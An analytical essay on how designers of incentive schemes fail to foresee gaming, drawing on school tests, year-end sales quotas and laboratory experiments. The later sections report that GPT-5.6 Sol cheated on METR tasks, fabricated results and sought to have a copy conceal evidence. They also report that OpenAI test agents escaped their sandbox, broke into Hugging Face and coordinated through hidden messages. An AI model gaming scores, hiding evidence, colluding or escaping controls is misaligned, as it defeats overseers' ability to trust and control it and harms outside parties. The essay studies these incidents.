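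Other ways of raising scores are more plausible examples of unawareness. Jacob and Levitt cite research that found schools trying to feed pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils more readily during testing periods. These studies don't establish that designers of testing policies never think about school lunches, though that is easy to believe. Jacob and Levitt suggest that foreseeing every way to game such a scheme may be impossible. A designer who agrees is aware that she may be missing some actions, even if she has never thought about lunches.

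### Sales that arrive just before the year ends

Salespeople often earn a bonus for reaching an annual quota, so one extra order can be worth a great deal to them or nothing. Suppose the quota is 1 million and a salesperson has sold 980,000 by late December. A customer plans to order 30,000 worth of goods in January. The salesperson can earn the bonus by offering a discount for ordering in December, but the firm then gets a lower price for an order it would have received anyway. A colleague who has sold only 700,000 may instead delay orders until January to get a head start on next year's quota.

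In 1998 Paul Oyer looked for such behaviour in the sales of manufacturing firms across many industries. Because a firm's financial year need not match the calendar year, he could separate the effect of its year-end from ordinary seasonal changes. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. Prices also moved over the financial year in a way that fitted his explanation.

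The figures cover whole firms, so they don't show which orders a salesperson moved. Some of the year-end rise may come from people working harder to reach their quotas, which is what the firm pays them to do. Some of the fall afterwards may come from people resting. Executives may also want a strong finish to the year because their own pay often depends on it.

Oyer's data don't cover what the people who set the quotas expected. But managers are unlikely to remain unaware of the pattern, because it returns every year in figures they see. A manager might overlook it when she first introduces a quota, but if she keeps the quota for ten years, she has probably decided that the extra effort, or her own bonus, is worth the distortion.

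### Experiments with hidden outcomes

Experimenters can create unawareness in the laboratory by leaving something out of the instructions. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, used this method to test an assumption behind most of the contract models, that a person who learns of a new possibility takes it into account but becomes no more or less averse to risk. The manager in Auster's model, for example, wants compensation once he hears about a possible recall, but he doesn't become more averse to other risks. If he did, telling him would cost the owner more than the model predicts.

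The 437 participants, nearly all of them students, each made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure sum. The first 16 and last 16 choices used the same lottery. The middle 16 used a different one, with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25, and one group saw only the three highest prizes. The prizes this group saw implied an average value of $17.32, but the true average was $13. When the lottery paid a hidden prize, the screen announced a surprise and showed that prize from then on.

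Ma and Schipper described the odds as ratios, such as "twice as likely", because probabilities that added up to less than 100 per cent would have revealed that some prizes were hidden. Two other groups knew this. Another group saw all the prizes but not all the odds, and a control group saw all of both.

Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in how they valued the original lottery, with one exception. Among the 138 participants whose choices were consistent both before and after, those who had faced unknown odds changed their valuation. These participants had seen every prize, so the change was not a response to unawareness.

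The result surprised Ma and Schipper, who had expected an effect. They called their test weak. It used one lottery, and discovering a hidden prize in a game is much milder than discovering that your product harms people. An earlier experiment by Friederike Mengel and colleagues had found that people became more cautious after facing hidden outcomes. Ma and Schipper suspect that those participants still expected hidden outcomes in the second part of the experiment, when there were none.

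Some of the unaware group may not have been entirely unaware either. Like Chen and Zhao's professor, they received an offer that looked too good to be true, because the lottery apparently paid at least $14 and the sure sums offered instead were as low as $9. Participants who wondered what the catch was had become aware that they might be missing something.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

A laboratory experiment has also tested the argument that unaware buyers can't learn from a seller's silence. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) describes it as the first experiment on unawareness in games. In it, 378 participants traded an imaginary good at $4 a unit. The buyer chose between one and four units. The seller knew the quality and could be vague about it, but could not lie.

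For the first 15 rounds the good varied only in quality. In the 16th it also had one of two versions of a feature, and one version made a low-quality good worse. In half of the sessions the experimenter told the buyers about the feature, and in the rest they heard about it only if the seller mentioned it.

Suppose the good had low quality and the bad version of the feature. A buyer who knew this would do best to buy one unit and end up with $14. A buyer who had never heard of the feature would buy two units, expecting to end up with $16, but would end up with $8. The seller would earn $8 instead of $4 by not mentioning the feature.

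With goods of this kind, the seller's message and the buyer's purchase matched full disclosure in 15 of 35 pairs when buyers knew about the feature, and in 5 of 23 when they didn't. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but if unawareness had no effect, one at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The theory also predicts full disclosure in all 35 pairs in which buyers knew about the feature, not just 15. Real buyers seem to draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory assumes, even when they know which feature the seller hasn't mentioned. Li and Schipper labelled this draft preliminary and wanted more data.

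None of these experiments has an unaware principal write a contract. The buyer in Li and Schipper's experiment comes closest, but she doesn't decide how to reward the seller, and he takes no hidden action. *The Unawareness Bibliography*, a list of research up to February 2025, includes dozens of theoretical papers but no title that mentions such an experiment.

Such an experiment could adapt Ma and Schipper's method. Some participants would act as employers and set a bonus, while others would act as workers with a trick that did not appear on the employers' screens. One group of employers would know about the trick and how often workers use it, another would know only that the list of actions might be incomplete, and a third would suspect nothing. The experimenter could then see whether employers who suspect a gap choose a share of output, as Carroll's principal does, and whether unsuspecting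 ones change the bonus as soon as they hear of the trick. Participants surprised once may distrust later instructions, which is why Ma and Schipper planned to exclude their unaware group from future experiments.

### AI systems that score without doing the task

AI developers often use automatic scoring to train systems and test what they can do. Some systems find ways to score well without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

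METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task rules out. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested the same way. For example, the model sometimes obtained hidden information about the answer it was supposed to work out. The result depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
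|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR knew that models might cheat, since it already had a standard rule that cheating counts as failure. OpenAI knew too. According to R&D World, it admitted in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model had cheated on tasks and made up research results. METR seems to have been surprised by how much of the result would depend on cheating, which is closer to misjudging a probability than to unawareness. Some of the model's methods may have been new to the task designers, but METR does not say which.

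Like the general standard that Chung and Fortnow's legislator preferred, METR's rule doesn't require a list of forbidden tricks. But any cheating that METR missed would count as a success and make the time horizon look longer.

For this reason, a fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would then probably notice more serious problems as well. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. (OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

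### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test environment was supposed to have no unrestricted internet access. While trying to score well on their tasks, many copies of the models, working as agents, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

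METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Early on, they had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As METR understood it, OpenAI had not included that check.

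The three-way test gives different results for different parts of the incident:

| What the agents did | What people at OpenAI had in mind | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to score without solving the task | OpenAI had reported such behaviour in GPT-5.6 | Foreseen |
| Reached the internet without permission | The environment had controls to prevent this | Foreseen, but judged unlikely to succeed |
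| Left one another messages | Some staff saw it in May, but the managers in charge of incidents had not grasped it by early July | Perhaps unforeseen until May |
| Risked failing their own tasks to help the group | Neither report mentions that anyone expected it | Perhaps unforeseen |

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents first used a shared software service to leave each other notes during training in May, a use it calls unexpected. By about 26 May, one of its teams had noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents that were using the notes, but advised that the test could continue. Those staff were therefore aware of the behaviour and judged that it did not call for stopping the test.

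According to OpenAI, even on 5 and 6 July the managers responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered. As in Chicago, some people in the organisation knew about an action while others with the authority to respond did not.

On those two days OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restricted what agents could do with the shared service. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages, and they then found another way out to the internet. OpenAI had in effect extended a forbidden list, unaware of the routes still missing from it. But once it knew that agents were looking for a way out, it could have kept the tests on hold or cut the connection altogether, even without knowing those routes.

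The designers knew that agents might cheat, but they had also unintentionally made some tasks impossible to solve. METR found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, however large the reward for success, so any trick with some chance of working is more attractive.

The agents who helped the group are harder to fit into the models. Some risked their own scores by taking part in experiments to gather information for others. In the standard model, each agent cares only about its own pay, so a designer who relied on it would not have expected agents to take such risks for one another, even if she had thought of the messages.

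Both reports are limited as evidence of what OpenAI had foreseen. OpenAI wrote its own after the event, when admitting surprise was less embarrassing than admitting it had ignored a warning. The dated alarms and decisions in its report are therefore better evidence than the word "unexpected", and OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. For the METR inquiry, three people spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. They did not examine the events of May or how OpenAI had handled the problem, so their report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of what the staff had expected.

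### Recording expectations in advance

The dates in an incident report can show who knew what, and when. But companies investigate failures that do harm. They rarely publish reports on tricks they foresaw and blocked, and can't report on tricks nobody has noticed, so we can't use incident reports to measure how often designers miss an action. School and sales records are better for measuring how common an action is, because they include ordinary cases as well as scandals, but they don't show what the designer was thinking. In an experiment we know what participants were told, but the experimenter chose what to leave out.

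A developer could collect better evidence by listing, before each test, every unwelcome action she can think of. She would give each one a probability and mark those she was prepared to accept. If the system then did something on the list that she had thought unlikely, she misjudged it. If it did something that was not on the list, she may well have been unaware of it, although she may also have forgotten to write it down. She would have to describe each action in enough detail to suggest a safeguard, since otherwise she could write "the system may cheat" and claim to have foreseen everything.
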